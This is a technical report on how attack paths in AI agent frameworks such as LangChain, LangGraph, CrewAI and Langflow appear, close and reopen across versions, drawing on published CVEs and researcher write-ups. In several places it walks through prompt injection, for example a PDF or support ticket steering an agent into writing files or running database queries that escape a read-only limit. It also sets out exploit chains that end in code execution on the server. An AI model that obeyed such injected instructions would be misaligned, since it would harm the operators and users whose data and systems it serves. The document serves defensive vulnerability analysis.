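# Mapping Attack Paths in AI Agent Frameworks Across Versions

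## Agent frameworks, reachable attack paths and versions

An agent framework is a software library or platform that runs a language model in a loop with tools, memory and stored state. A language model on its own only produces text. The framework turns some of that text into actions, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message, then returns the result to the model and repeats. LangChain, CrewAI, Langroid, Agno and PraisonAI are open-source examples. Companies build support assistants, coding agents and office automation on these frameworks, and those products can inherit the frameworks' security flaws.

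Agent frameworks change quickly, and a new version can open a route by which an outsider reaches something dangerous, close one, or move it to another part of the code. Mapping attack paths across versions means finding these routes in each version and comparing the results. Testers need to do this because a statement like "version 2.3 is vulnerable" leaves out most of what determines whether anyone can do harm.

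### One turn of the loop

LangChain, the company behind the LangChain framework, defines an agent as a model calling tools in a loop until a task is complete. A tool is a function that the model can call through the framework. OpenAI's guide *Running agents* describes how the loop works in that company's own agent library. The library calls the model with the prepared input and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the library executes them and calls the model again. If the model has handed the job to a more specialised agent, the library switches to that agent. If the output is a final answer, the run ends. LangChain's default limit is 9,999 steps, but the company recommends a lower limit in production.

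Suppose a housing association runs a repairs assistant on an agent framework. Tenants email the assistant, which looks up the tenancy, reads any attachment and writes a work order into a folder that contractors check. An email arrives at a web endpoint, an address where the server accepts requests. The framework puts the email into a prompt with the association's instructions and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request to run the attachment reader on a certain file. The framework matches the tool's name to a function and runs it with the arguments the model supplied, a step called dispatch. The framework then adds the attachment's text to the prompt and runs the model again, and the model outputs a request to write a work order.

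The framework also saves state. In LangGraph, LangChain's library for agents with lasting state, a checkpointer saves a snapshot at each step and groups the snapshots by conversation, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*. LangChain's *Persistence* describes a separate component, the store, that keeps facts across conversations. So text from an attachment that the repairs assistant processed on Monday can return to the prompt when the tenant writes again on Thursday.

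Throughout the loop, the model proposes actions and the framework executes them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the framework must validate before running it. They put user input, outside content and tool output in the same untrusted category.

### Where the flaws occur

Most security problems occur where the framework turns text into action. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) examines four such points (tool loading, dispatch, expression evaluation and file tools) and states an invariant for each, meaning a security rule that should hold whatever path leads there. State storage and web endpoints also belong in this group, and the same reasoning gives rules for them.

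| Component | Its job in the repairs assistant | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool loading | Finds the code behind each tool's name | Untrusted names or files never cause local code to load unless the operator has allowed it |
| Dispatch | Runs the function the model named | Only an authorised sender can trigger a tool |
| Expression evaluation | Works out a cost from a formula the model wrote | A formula never reaches the programming language's dangerous built-in functions |
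| File tools | Read attachments and write work orders | Reads and writes stay inside the workspace |
| State storage | Saves and reloads conversations | Saved data comes back as data, never as code or as part of a query |
| Web endpoints | Receive emails and requests | Only callers with permission can start a run or read a conversation |

Web developers have been making these mistakes for decades. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) on packages related to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), with 22 each. The study found no type of coding weakness specific to language models, but an agent changes who can supply the dangerous input.

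### Prompt injection

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. In the indirect form, the application itself adds the attacker's instructions to the prompt from a document, web page, email or tool result, so the attacker never talks to the agent. For example, a tenant's PDF could contain a sentence telling the assistant to save the work order under a different name in a different place. Jailbreaking, a separate but overlapping idea, usually means getting a model to break its safety policies.

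Models do not reliably separate instructions from the content around them, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The model therefore can't be relied on to block an attack path, since any input it receives may become the argument of a tool call. Garware tests only whether the framework enforces its rule once a bad input has arrived, not how often a model would produce one.

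### Attack paths and reachability

An entry point is a place where outside input enters the system, such as a web endpoint, a chat message, a retrieved document or a tool result. A sink is an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its input, such as running code or writing a file. An attack path is a route from an entry point to a sink, plus the conditions that must hold along it. One path in the repairs assistant starts at the PDF, passes through the model and the dispatch step, and ends where the file tool writes to disk. If the tool accepts any filename, an outsider can make it write outside the folder, which violates the workspace invariant.

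A path is reachable when all its conditions hold in a given version, configuration and deployment. For a path p, a version v, a configuration c and a deployment d (which includes the network, the connected tools and the model):

reachable(p, v, c, d) = present(p, v) ∧ enabled(p, v, c) ∧ exposed(p, d) ∧ usable-input(p, v, c, d)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all four conditions must hold: the version contains the flawed code, the configuration enables it, the deployment exposes an entry point to an attacker, and the attacker's input reaches the sink in a form that still does damage, without being sanitized on the way. "Enabled" depends on both configuration and version because the version supplies the default for every setting the operator doesn't change.

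The attack path fails if any one condition is false. If the association switched off the file-writing tool, the flaw would still be in the installed code, but nobody could use it by this route. The same would be true if the assistant took repair requests only through a form with fixed choices and no free text. In *From SQLi to RCE* (2026), Porat, a researcher at the security company Check Point, describes a real example, a chain of flaws in LangGraph that threatened only teams that ran their own server with SQLite or Redis storage and let users control a filter on the conversation history.

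Software suppliers already use a list much like this one. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, gives suppliers five standard reasons for declaring a product "not affected" by a known vulnerability:

- the component is absent;
- the component is there but the vulnerable code is not;
- the code can never run in this product;
- an attacker cannot control it;
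- a built-in protection already blocks the attack.

For example, applications that used the OpenSSL encryption library only to generate random numbers were safe from the Heartbleed flaw because they never called the vulnerable function. Checkmarx, which sells code scanners, documents a variant of the list in which a missing configuration setting and a missing environment are separate reasons.

The VEX reasons for declaring a product "not affected" need care when the product is an agent. CISA allows the reason "an attacker cannot control it" where control would require exploiting at least one other vulnerability, and leaves chained attacks out of scope. That limit is sensible for ordinary applications, but in an agent the other vulnerability is very often prompt injection, which is nearly always available. A supplier could therefore declare its agent "not affected" by a file-writing flaw because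 only the agent's own model chooses the filename, when in practice an attacker could control that choice through prompt injection.

The word "reachable" also has a narrower use. GitLab's *Static reachability analysis* marks a package as reachable when a scan confirms that the application's code uses it. This helps sort a long list of alerts but covers only part of the formula. It doesn't establish exposure or attacker control, even when analysts also compute routes on a graph of function calls.

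### Three sets of paths

Hold the configuration and the deployment fixed, and let P(v) be the set of paths reachable in version v. An upgrade from v to w then sorts all the paths into three sets:

- added: the paths in P(w) that are not in P(v);
- removed: the paths in P(v) that are not in P(w);
- unchanged: the paths in both.

Suppose the housing association upgrades its framework from version 2.3 to 2.4. The new release confines the file-writing tool to its folder, which removes the path from the PDF to a file elsewhere on the disk. The attachment reader lacks the same check, and the developers did not change it, so a PDF can still make the assistant read a private file and quote it in a reply. The release also adds a tool, on by default, that fetches suppliers' web pages. Each page is a new entry point, and because anything in the prompt can influence any tool call, each entry point can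 add as many paths as the agent has sinks.

The release notes would probably list the confined folder and the new tool, but they would not list the attachment reader, because it did not change. Unchanged paths are therefore easy to overlook, and some are closely related to the path the developers just fixed.

Comparing the sets requires deciding when two paths are the same. If a tester identifies paths by function name, renaming a function will seem to remove one path and add another. If the tester uses only the entry point and sink, two separate routes to the same file operation merge into one, and a fix that closes one route seems to have done nothing or, worse, to have closed both. A workable approach, which still requires some judgement, is to identify each path by its entry point, its sink and the main steps between them, and to match renamed functions by hand.

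### Version numbers and affected ranges

Most frameworks number their releases major.minor.patch. LangChain follows the usual convention, in which a major release (1.0.0 to 2.0.0) may break existing code, a minor release (1.0.0 to 1.1.0) adds features compatibly, and a patch release (1.0.0 to 1.0.1) fixes bugs and security problems. Packages below 1.0 have weaker compatibility guarantees, and LangChain warns that the interface of its own Deep Agents package may change between minor versions. Developers can use version numbers to judge whether their code will keep working, but not how attack paths have changed, because a minor release that adds a tool can add more paths than a major one.

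Vendors also maintain several release lines at once. LangChain supports version 1.x while keeping the older 0.3 line in maintenance until December 2026, so a fix can come out twice under unrelated version numbers. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists as affected all versions below 0.3.81 and those from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. Upgrading from 0.3.81 to 1.2.4 would therefore have reintroduced the flaw.

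A version range like this shows only whether the code is present, which is the first condition. GitHub's advisory also lists twelve kinds of use that make an application vulnerable. For example, the list includes one version of an event-streaming function but not its successor, which is safe.

An application also contains transitive dependencies, which are packages that its developers never chose but that the installer fetches automatically because other packages need them. The framework itself may be split into packages with separate version numbers. Porat gives the fixed versions for LangGraph as 1.0.10 for the main package, 3.0.1 for SQLite storage and 1.0.2 for Redis storage. The product name in a vulnerability record can also mislead. GitHub lists the serialisation flaw under the package langchain-core, while MITRE's record of the same flaw (2025), in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities,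 gives the product as "langchain", which is also the name of a separate package. Operators can at least know which code is running if they pin each dependency, which means fixing it to one exact version.

Published ranges of affected versions can be wrong. For a flaw in a CrewAI tool that writes files, the CVE record gives no fixed version, and third-party databases inferred that the problem ended with 1.10.2rc1. Garware ran the later release 1.11.0 and found that the tool still wrote outside its folder. The tool no longer did so in 1.11.1. For a tool-loading flaw in PraisonAI, the advisories list 4.5.139 as the fixed release, but Garware inspected the published packages and found that the guard first appeared in 4.5.140.

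### Four things that can change

A code upgrade is the most visible change to a framework and has a version number, but it can also change default settings. The LangChain fix turned off automatic loading of secrets from the server's environment, which was previously on by default. Operators who had never touched that setting got a different configuration without making any edits. GitHub describes the new defaults as breaking changes for some uses, although they came in a patch release.

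Tools can change without a new release. Many agents connect to tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard that lets agents query which services are available (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025, *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*). Those tools run on separate servers, whose owners can change them at any time. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks in which the set of tools, or their names and descriptions, changes mid-session.

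The model is the fourth thing that can change. LangChain lets developers choose it with a short identifier string, so they can replace it by editing one line, without changing any package version. A new model can follow hidden instructions more or less readily than the old one, which changes how often an attacker's input reaches a sink in usable form. If the housing association upgrades its framework and switches models on the same day, and an attack that used to work now fails, the tester cannot tell whether the new file check stopped it or the new model never produced the bad filename.

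## What published vulnerability reports show

Published vulnerability reports can help a tester who cannot tell which of several changes stopped an attack, because each describes a path someone has traced from an entry point to a sink, with at least some of its conditions. The researcher who found the flaw may describe the whole path. The project's maintainers publish an advisory with the affected and fixed versions, MITRE's catalogue adds a short record, and journalists summarise the result. These accounts are evidence about individual cases. They can establish that a path existed and how it worked, but they often differ on details that determine whether a particular installation is at risk.

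### From a history filter to running code

LangGraph's function get_state_history() returns the snapshots that the checkpointer has saved, so that an application can show a user earlier conversations or go back to an earlier step. The application can narrow the results with a filter, a set of field names and values. Porat describes how an attacker could get from that filter to running code on the server:

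1. A user sends a filter, and the application passes it to the history function unchanged.
2. The SQLite storage component turns the filter into a database query. It treats the values as plain data but copies the field names straight into the text of the query, so whoever chooses the names can rewrite the query. This is a SQL injection (CVE-2025-67644).
3. The rewritten query returns a row that the attacker made up.
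4. LangGraph takes that row for a saved snapshot and rebuilds the objects in it. Its snapshots use msgpack, a compact binary format, with an extension that lets the stored data name a function for the framework to call. LangGraph did not restrict which function. This is unsafe deserialisation (CVE-2026-28277).
5. The function runs on the server with the application's own access.

No language model takes part in the attack, so the attacker doesn't need prompt injection. The attacker also never writes to the database, because the forged row exists only in the query's results (Morphic, *The Runtime Is the Bug*, 2026). The maintainers' advisory on the deserialisation flaw, GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), however, rates it as moderate on the assumption that an attacker can already alter stored snapshots. Their advisory on the injection, GitHub's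 *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), covers unauthorised database queries but not code execution. Read separately, the advisories describe a data leak and a hardening measure. Combined, the flaws gave an outsider control of the server and with it, according to Check Point, the agent's API keys, its full conversation history and a foothold in the internal network.

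The flaws affect only teams that host LangGraph themselves, store snapshots in SQLite or Redis, let users control the history filter, and run package versions older than the fixes. The SQLite flaw can be exploited only if users control the filter's field names, not just its values. The Redis flaw is a separate, similar injection flaw (CVE-2026-27022).

"Users" may be a wide group here. Check Point notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach the server counts as a user unless the team adds a login.

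LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not vulnerable. Porat attributes this to its use of PostgreSQL. GitHub explains more exactly that customers of the service cannot choose their own checkpointer, so the flawed SQLite code never runs there. Using PostgreSQL does not in itself prevent injection. Porat found that the PostgreSQL checkpointer also copied some values into its queries, such as the maximum number of results. These should be numbers, but Python does not enforce that. The LangChain team fixed those queries too, but did not count the results limit as a vulnerability, reasoning that an application would have to accept unchecked text where the interface specifies a number.

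Check Point describes the whole chain as exploitable with either SQLite or Redis, but the published reports support code execution through SQLite and only data exposure through Redis. In GitHub's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026), the stated damage is that one customer could read another's conversations. The Redis package in that report is written in JavaScript, while the advisory on the deserialisation flaw covers LangGraph's Python package.

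### Checking the fixed versions

The project's own advisories give these fixes:

| Flaw | Package | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CVE-2025-67644) | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite, Python | 3.0.1 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CVE-2026-28277) | langgraph, Python | 1.0.10 |
| Redis query injection (CVE-2026-27022) | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis, JavaScript | 1.0.2 |

Other accounts differ on the fixes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the Redis problem affected versions before 1.0.1. The advisory, Porat and GitLab's database entry, *CVE-2026-27022* (2026), all put the fix at 1.0.2, so a team that stopped at 1.0.1 would still be running the flawed code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) incorrectly lists no public patch for the deserialisation flaw. Porat's article places the deserialisation fix in a different package, langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1. Both version numbers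 are probably right, but a tester has to check them separately.

Upgrading to 1.0.10 doesn't fully remove the unsafe deserialisation. The release added a strict mode, in which LangGraph rebuilds only objects on an approved list, but left it off by default. According to GitHub, LangGraph by default still rebuilds every type of object and only logs a warning about unregistered ones. Even in strict mode, a storage component that cannot receive the approved list may skip the check. A scanner that compares version numbers would mark such an installation as fixed, although under the reachability formula the dangerous step is still present and enabled.

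The SQLite fix, released on 10 December 2025, broke the chain three weeks after Porat reported the flaws. The deserialisation change followed on 5 March 2026. Between the two releases, the sink remained in place, but the known way for an outsider to reach it was closed.

Porat's article of 11 June 2026 also examined snapshots stored as JSON and concluded that this route did not lead to code execution. Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) described a flaw in that route. Someone able to alter stored snapshots could make LangGraph rebuild unexpected objects from JSON, possibly leading to code execution. The flaw is fixed in langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Langchain/Langgraph-Checkpoint-Mongodb package* (2026) reports a query injection flaw in the MongoDB storage component. SQLite, Redis and MongoDB storage each needed a separate fix for the same kind of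 mistake.

### One flaw, two ranges, four conditions

LangChain's CVE-2026-44843 is another flaw in how a framework rebuilds objects. LangChain can convert its own objects, such as messages and prompt templates, into text and back. Some older functions converted the text back using the most permissive setting, which allowed any type of object on LangChain's trusted list. The flaw is narrower than LangGraph's because an attacker could not create arbitrary Python objects. But they could insert a forged message into the saved chat history, where it would influence later answers, or create an object that contacts an outside server or reads credentials as it starts up.

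GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) lists two affected ranges of the package langchain-core, versions below 0.3.85 and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.3.3. These ranges include 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, the releases that fixed LangChain's earlier serialisation flaw. A team that had responded to the earlier advisory by pinning the minimum safe version was on an affected version again by May 2026.

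Whether an attacker could do anything with that depends on four conditions, all of which must hold:

- the application accepts structured input, such as JSON, from an untrusted source;
- it does not reduce that input to a fixed, inert form before calling LangChain;
- the attacker's nested data survives in the inputs or outputs of the run;
- the application uses one of the affected functions, which are an older wrapper for chat history and two older ways of streaming events.

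If the repairs assistant passes each email to LangChain as one plain string, the installed code contains the flaw but nobody can reach it. If the association later adds a web form and a developer forwards the form's whole JSON body to save time, an attacker can reach the flaw, provided the assistant also uses the old chat-history wrapper. No package version has to change. The association could not have learned from the advisory when this happened, because the change was in its own code.

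LangChain's fix included deprecating the three older functions, so teams that use them need to plan a migration as well as an upgrade.

### Six frameworks at Black Hat

Porat's LangGraph work was part of a larger project. Porat and Shahar Tal, who heads agentic security innovation at Check Point, presented it at the Black Hat USA security conference on 5 August 2026 in a talk titled "No Tools Required" (Vaughan, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). The talk covered eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The two researchers had spent about a year auditing frameworks, assuming that prompt injection would succeed and examining what the framework then did with the attacker's content. In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal said they focused on frameworks because most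 earlier work had attacked either the model or one badly built tool, while a flaw in the framework could affect every agent built on it, whatever tools it had.

According to LangChain's advisories on its serialisation flaws, the danger depends on particular functions and particular kinds of input. Tal's claim in the interview that any agent relying on LangChain could have been attacked therefore needs some qualification. An audit of a framework finds flaws that many applications might inherit, but not every application necessarily has a reachable path to them.

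The flaws were of long-known types, like those in GitHub's advisories on language-model packages. Morphic, relaying a report in The Register, lists insecure deserialisation, server-side request forgery (making the server send requests for the attacker), path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and use-after-free (using memory the program has already released).

In CrewAI, the vulnerability was in how it read PDFs. The developers called a library function to extract text, and Tal doubts they realised that the call also processes images, fonts and compressed data, using a vulnerable parser that he dates to 2005. If the repairs assistant had this flaw, a tenant's PDF attachment could be used to attack the server before the model read any of it.

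According to Morphic, the flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework let one user's injected content place a harmful object in a saved checkpoint, and the object would run on the server when another user rewound the session. A test that follows one conversation from start to finish would not detect it.

Google's ADK had a built-in development assistant that could write files. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the assistant's web endpoint had no authentication by default, did not appear in the list of applications, and went online when a developer deployed to Google's cloud with ADK's own command.

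The vendors' responses varied:

| Vendor | Response | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Fixed the three LangGraph flaws between December 2025 and March 2026 | Yes, three |
| Microsoft | Paid $10,000 and changed how the framework stores checkpoints | No, because the framework was not yet generally available |
| Google | Initially disputed the ADK finding, then made changes and paid $3,133.70 | No |

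Callahan calls Google's fix partial. Morphic could find no advisory from Google confirming the sequence of events, so the account of Google's conduct comes from the researchers and the press. Tal said most of the flaws were easy to fix and usually came from a missing check or a wrong calculation.

The totals can also mislead. Vaughan's headline refers to eleven CVEs, but the Google and Microsoft flaws received none. In the podcast, Tal gives totals of 21 findings and 12 CVEs, but these cover the whole year's work, including a separate study of the cloud company Cloudflare.

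Another talk at the same conference concerned tool dispatch. In July 2026, AWS, Google and Vercel fixed flaws that let an attacker trigger an agent's tools without a call from the model, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026). The attack required a request from a logged-in remote user at AWS, forged entries in the session history at Google, and hostile code already running inside the sandbox at Vercel.

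### When connecting an agent opens an old path

New code closed the LangGraph and LangChain paths, at least in part, but a path can also open when the code doesn't change. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, written by Park and published by the security company Trend Micro, describes an MCP server that was supposed to give agents read-only access to a PostgreSQL database. Researchers had published a way around the read-only restriction more than a year before. The version on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software packages, still contained the unpatched code, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times.

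Park argues that the flaw did little harm while no outsider could influence the queries, because nobody was likely to trigger it by accident. Then companies began connecting agents that read support tickets, so a stranger could write a ticket containing instructions that the agent would turn into database queries, including the kind that escapes the restriction. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* follows this route from a ticket to stolen credentials, with the agent using only tools that its owner had approved. In the reachability formula, "present" was already true, and "exposed" became true when the agent began reading strangers' text.

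"Dormant" is a slightly odd word for a flaw in an MCP server, since the server exists to connect agents to databases. The change was in whose words the agent read. An engineer asking an agent about the company's own database has no reason to attack it, but a member of the public filing a ticket might have one. Park's scenario is a demonstration, not a recorded break-in.

Datadog Security Labs had already warned that the reference version of this server, which Anthropic wrote and has since archived, allowed arbitrary database commands, and had advised against using it in production. Trend Micro reported the Docker Hub copy in January 2026, and it disappeared from the site soon afterwards. Copies already downloaded would have kept working.

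### Whose boundary is it?

Vendors and researchers often agree on how an attack path works but disagree on who should have blocked it. AWS has stated the vendors' position most clearly. Its July fix covered the managed service, but Strands, its open-source agent framework, still runs a tool without calling the model if the latest message in the history contains a call to that tool. An outside contributor proposed removing this shortcut in April 2026, and the proposal closed in June without being adopted. AWS told the researchers that the issue was the customer's responsibility under its shared-responsibility model, and it added a documentation page telling developers to build the message history themselves and not from anything a caller can influence.

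There is a good argument for this position. A framework has no way to determine whether an application wrote the messages it passes in or copied them from a web request, because only the application can identify its callers. Tight restrictions also break legitimate programs. LangGraph's strict mode can block the rebuilding of objects that an application depends on, which is presumably why the maintainers made it optional. The maintainers also point out that someone who can write to the snapshot store has usually caused a serious incident already, and that users whom an application allows to choose arbitrary filter fields probably have legitimate database access.

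The researchers' best reply is that application developers cannot defend a boundary they cannot see. A developer using a history filter has no indication from it that the framework handles values safely and field names unsafely. If CrewAI's own developers did not know what their PDF function did, their users had little chance of knowing. In Google's case, the framework's deployment command put the unprotected endpoint online. A fix in the framework also reaches every application that upgrades, whereas a warning in the documentation helps only the teams that read it.

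LangChain's advisories show that the assumption about trusted users is unstable. In December 2025, the maintainers said that people who could choose filter names would typically already have database access. In the Redis advisory two months later, they described user control over filter values as common in user-facing services. The statements do not strictly conflict, because one concerns names and the other values, but a developer who lets users choose one could easily let them choose both.

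In this disagreement, responsibility depends on what each side can know. Only the framework's developers can ensure safety when it depends on how the framework assembles a query or parses a file, so the SQLite injection is plainly their responsibility. The LangChain maintainers did fix it, whatever they thought about database access. The application has to do part of the work when safety depends on who is calling. Strands is a harder case because AWS doesn't run its customers' endpoints, whereas it could reject callers' tool calls in the managed service, where it does run the endpoint. Even so, a framework could refuse such calls by default and let developers who need the shortcut turn it on.

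Such a dispute can leave testers without version data. AWS has published no CVE, affected version range or patch notice for Strands, so a scanner that matches version numbers won't flag the attack path, which exists in any application that lets callers shape the history.

### Prevalence and unexamined paths

Flaws that a vendor accepts can be missing from the record, like disputed ones. Tal said that Cloudflare accepted two critical findings and paid for them, but issued no CVE or advisory, citing project policy. The affected software also runs outside Cloudflare, because people can download it as a package and host it themselves. Teams that pin a version need an announcement to learn that it has become unsafe, but a team that had pinned the January 2026 version would get no alert. Tal also found nothing about the flaws in the release notes of the version that fixed them.

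Case reports also provide little evidence of how many systems are at risk. Check Point puts LangGraph's downloads at about 46.5 million a month, but automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and the count does not separate SQLite users from PostgreSQL users. Neither Check Point nor the LangGraph maintainers estimate how many public applications let users control the history filter, which is the number that matters. The same caution applies to the 100,000 downloads of the PostgreSQL server.

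Readers also cannot rank frameworks by counting their advisories. Check Point found something significant in nearly every framework it examined, which suggests that careful audits usually find flaws, but this result does not cover the frameworks it did not examine. A framework with no CVEs may be secure, may not have had a serious audit, or may come from a vendor that does not issue them. One with many CVEs may have attracted more researchers, as LangGraph did. Porat notes that others independently found both its SQL injection and its msgpack flaw in late 2025. Repeat discoveries could mean that few flaws remain, or that researchers tend to look in the same places. The later JSON flaw is some evidence for the second explanation.

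AI models that search for flaws may reduce the amount of code that goes unexamined. The Hacker News reports that Vercel credited Anthropic's Claude, along with the company's security team, for contributing to a fix to tool approvals in June 2026. Tal expects most major codebases to adopt a cycle of automated discovery and repair over one to three years, but he had so far seen it in almost none of the frameworks he audited.

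Published reports give the least information about whether attackers have used a path. LangGraph's maintainers state in their advisories on its msgpack and JSON flaws that they have no evidence of exploitation. According to The Hacker News, the advisories on the tool-dispatch flaws at AWS, Google and Vercel leave open whether attackers have exploited them. A lack of evidence means little unless someone could have noticed an attack, as people could with Langflow, a visual tool for building agents.

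## Attacks observed on deployed versions

Langflow users build an agent by dragging components into a diagram, called a flow, which runs on a server. DataStax bought the company behind the open-source project in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax in early 2025, according to The Stack. The components contain Python code, and users can write their own. Because Langflow runs this code as part of normal use, its security depends on who can supply it.

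Langflow servers are attractive targets because flows often contain keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases. An owner can also publish a flow as a "playground" that strangers use without an account, which puts the server on the open internet. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a post by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, reports evidence of attacks on one Langflow flaw before 2026 and on eleven more by late August 2026.

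### Seven flaws by version

| Entry point and flaw | Made public | Affected versions | First fixed version | Earliest reported attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code validation (CVE-2025-3248) | 7 April 2025 | Before 1.3.0 | 1.3.0 | By 12 April 2025 |
| Code validation (CVE-2026-0768) | 9 January 2026 | Sources disagree | None recorded | 29 August 2026 |
| Public flow building (CVE-2026-33017) | 17 March 2026 | Up to 1.8.4 | 1.9.0 | 18 March 2026 |
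| File upload (CVE-2026-5027) | 27 March 2026 | Before 1.9.0 | 1.9.0 | 20 May 2026 |
| Agent-to-agent calls (CVE-2026-19286) | 24 August 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.11.1 | 1.11.2 | None in CISA's catalogue by 30 October |
| Login bypass (CVE-2026-93680) and code execution (CVE-2026-110186) | 28 October 2026 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 | None in CISA's catalogue by 30 October |

The code-validation endpoint checks Python that users write for their components. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that before version 1.3.0 the endpoint executed submitted code without requiring a login. The developers fixed this by requiring one.

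That remedy could not work for public flows, which exist so that people without accounts can use them. The public endpoint let a caller send a replacement definition of the flow, including code, and the server ran it. In The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, explains that this endpoint leads to the same code-running operation as CVE-2025-3248. It was a sibling path, meaning a second route to the same sink, and the fix in 1.3.0 did not cover it. Srivastava recommended that public flows run only the definition stored on the server.

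The first reports of this flaw gave 1.8.1 as the last vulnerable release, with a fix only in a development build. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, later listed every release up to 1.8.4 as affected. A team that moved from 1.8.1 to 1.8.2 because of the first reports would have stayed vulnerable.

The upload flaw is a path traversal. Langflow did not sanitize the names of uploaded files, so a caller could write a file anywhere the server process had access and then get code to run. Tenable, the security company that found the flaw, lists version 1.9.0 as the fix. It tried to contact the maintainers three times in January and February 2026 before publishing, according to The Hacker News (2026).

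### Repairs that needed repairing

The public flow endpoint needed more fixes after 1.9.0:

- In 1.9.2, the developers again stopped callers from supplying their own Python. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes a flaw so close to CVE-2026-33017 that either the repair in 1.9.0 was incomplete or the two records overlap.
- By 1.10.1, Langflow had a guard that rejected public flows containing components able to run code. It worked from a list of forbidden components, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) names three that the list omitted. A bulletin from IBM (2026) with the same affected range and severity score gives 1.10.2 as the fix.
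- In 1.11.2, the developers fixed a path traversal in the same endpoint that let anyone read files from the server, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*.

The agent-to-agent flaw involved the same guard. This newer Langflow feature lets outside agents call one of Langflow's own agents, and IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* explains that the feature's route never ran the check that the other public routes ran, which reopened an old problem. An attacker could reach the flaw only if the operator had switched the feature on and published an agent flow that required no authentication.

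One of the October flaws, according to IBM, allows code execution through the listing of tools over MCP. IBM's August bulletin had already reported that Langflow treated some anonymous MCP callers as the system's superuser, and had called that flaw an incomplete fix of an earlier one. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) also describes one of the four flaws in the October bulletin as an incomplete fix, in this case of a control on automatic login. Version 1.12.8, which the project released on the same day as 1.13.0, still has all four flaws.

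Advisories are a poor guide to when a flaw entered the code. IBM starts the affected range at 1.0.0 for the MCP and agent-to-agent flaws, as it does for the others. But 1.0.0 dates from mid-2024, before either protocol was public, so those two flaws must have entered the code later. A module for the testing toolkit Metasploit that checks for the October login bypass covers only 1.5.0 to 1.11.4. OSV lists CVE-2026-33017 as present in every release back to 0.0.31 only because it has no record of which version introduced it. Tenable gives no starting version for the upload flaw, so its age is unknown.

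### A flaw with no recorded fix

No source lists a fixed version for CVE-2026-0768, the other code-validation flaw in the table. Trend Micro's researchers reported it in July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to vendors. After two unanswered requests and a warning, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made it public in January and recommended restricting access to the product. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langflow package, versions [0,]* (2026) also lists no fixed version. On 1 September the developers tightened checks on component code in 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, but the vendor had not confirmed that this closed the flaw, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*.

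Two related flaws were also reported without a fix. The Zero Day Initiative (2026) published CVE-2026-0769, in the function that evaluates component code, with no fix released that day. For CVE-2026-0770, again in the validation endpoint, AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* found no patch as of 27 July, six days after CISA had listed it as exploited. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7873)* reports that IBM fixed a code-injection flaw in the validation endpoint in version 1.10.1. That fix may also cover one of the older flaws, but nobody has said so, so an operator would have to test it.

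The sources also disagree on which versions CVE-2026-0768 affects. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768*, a public vulnerability record, lists only 1.4.2. SecurityWeek lists every release up to 1.4.2, while the scanner vendor Pentest-Tools titles its entry *Langflow &lt;=1.2.x*. The scanner's range ends just before the release that added a login to the validation endpoint.

### Automatic login

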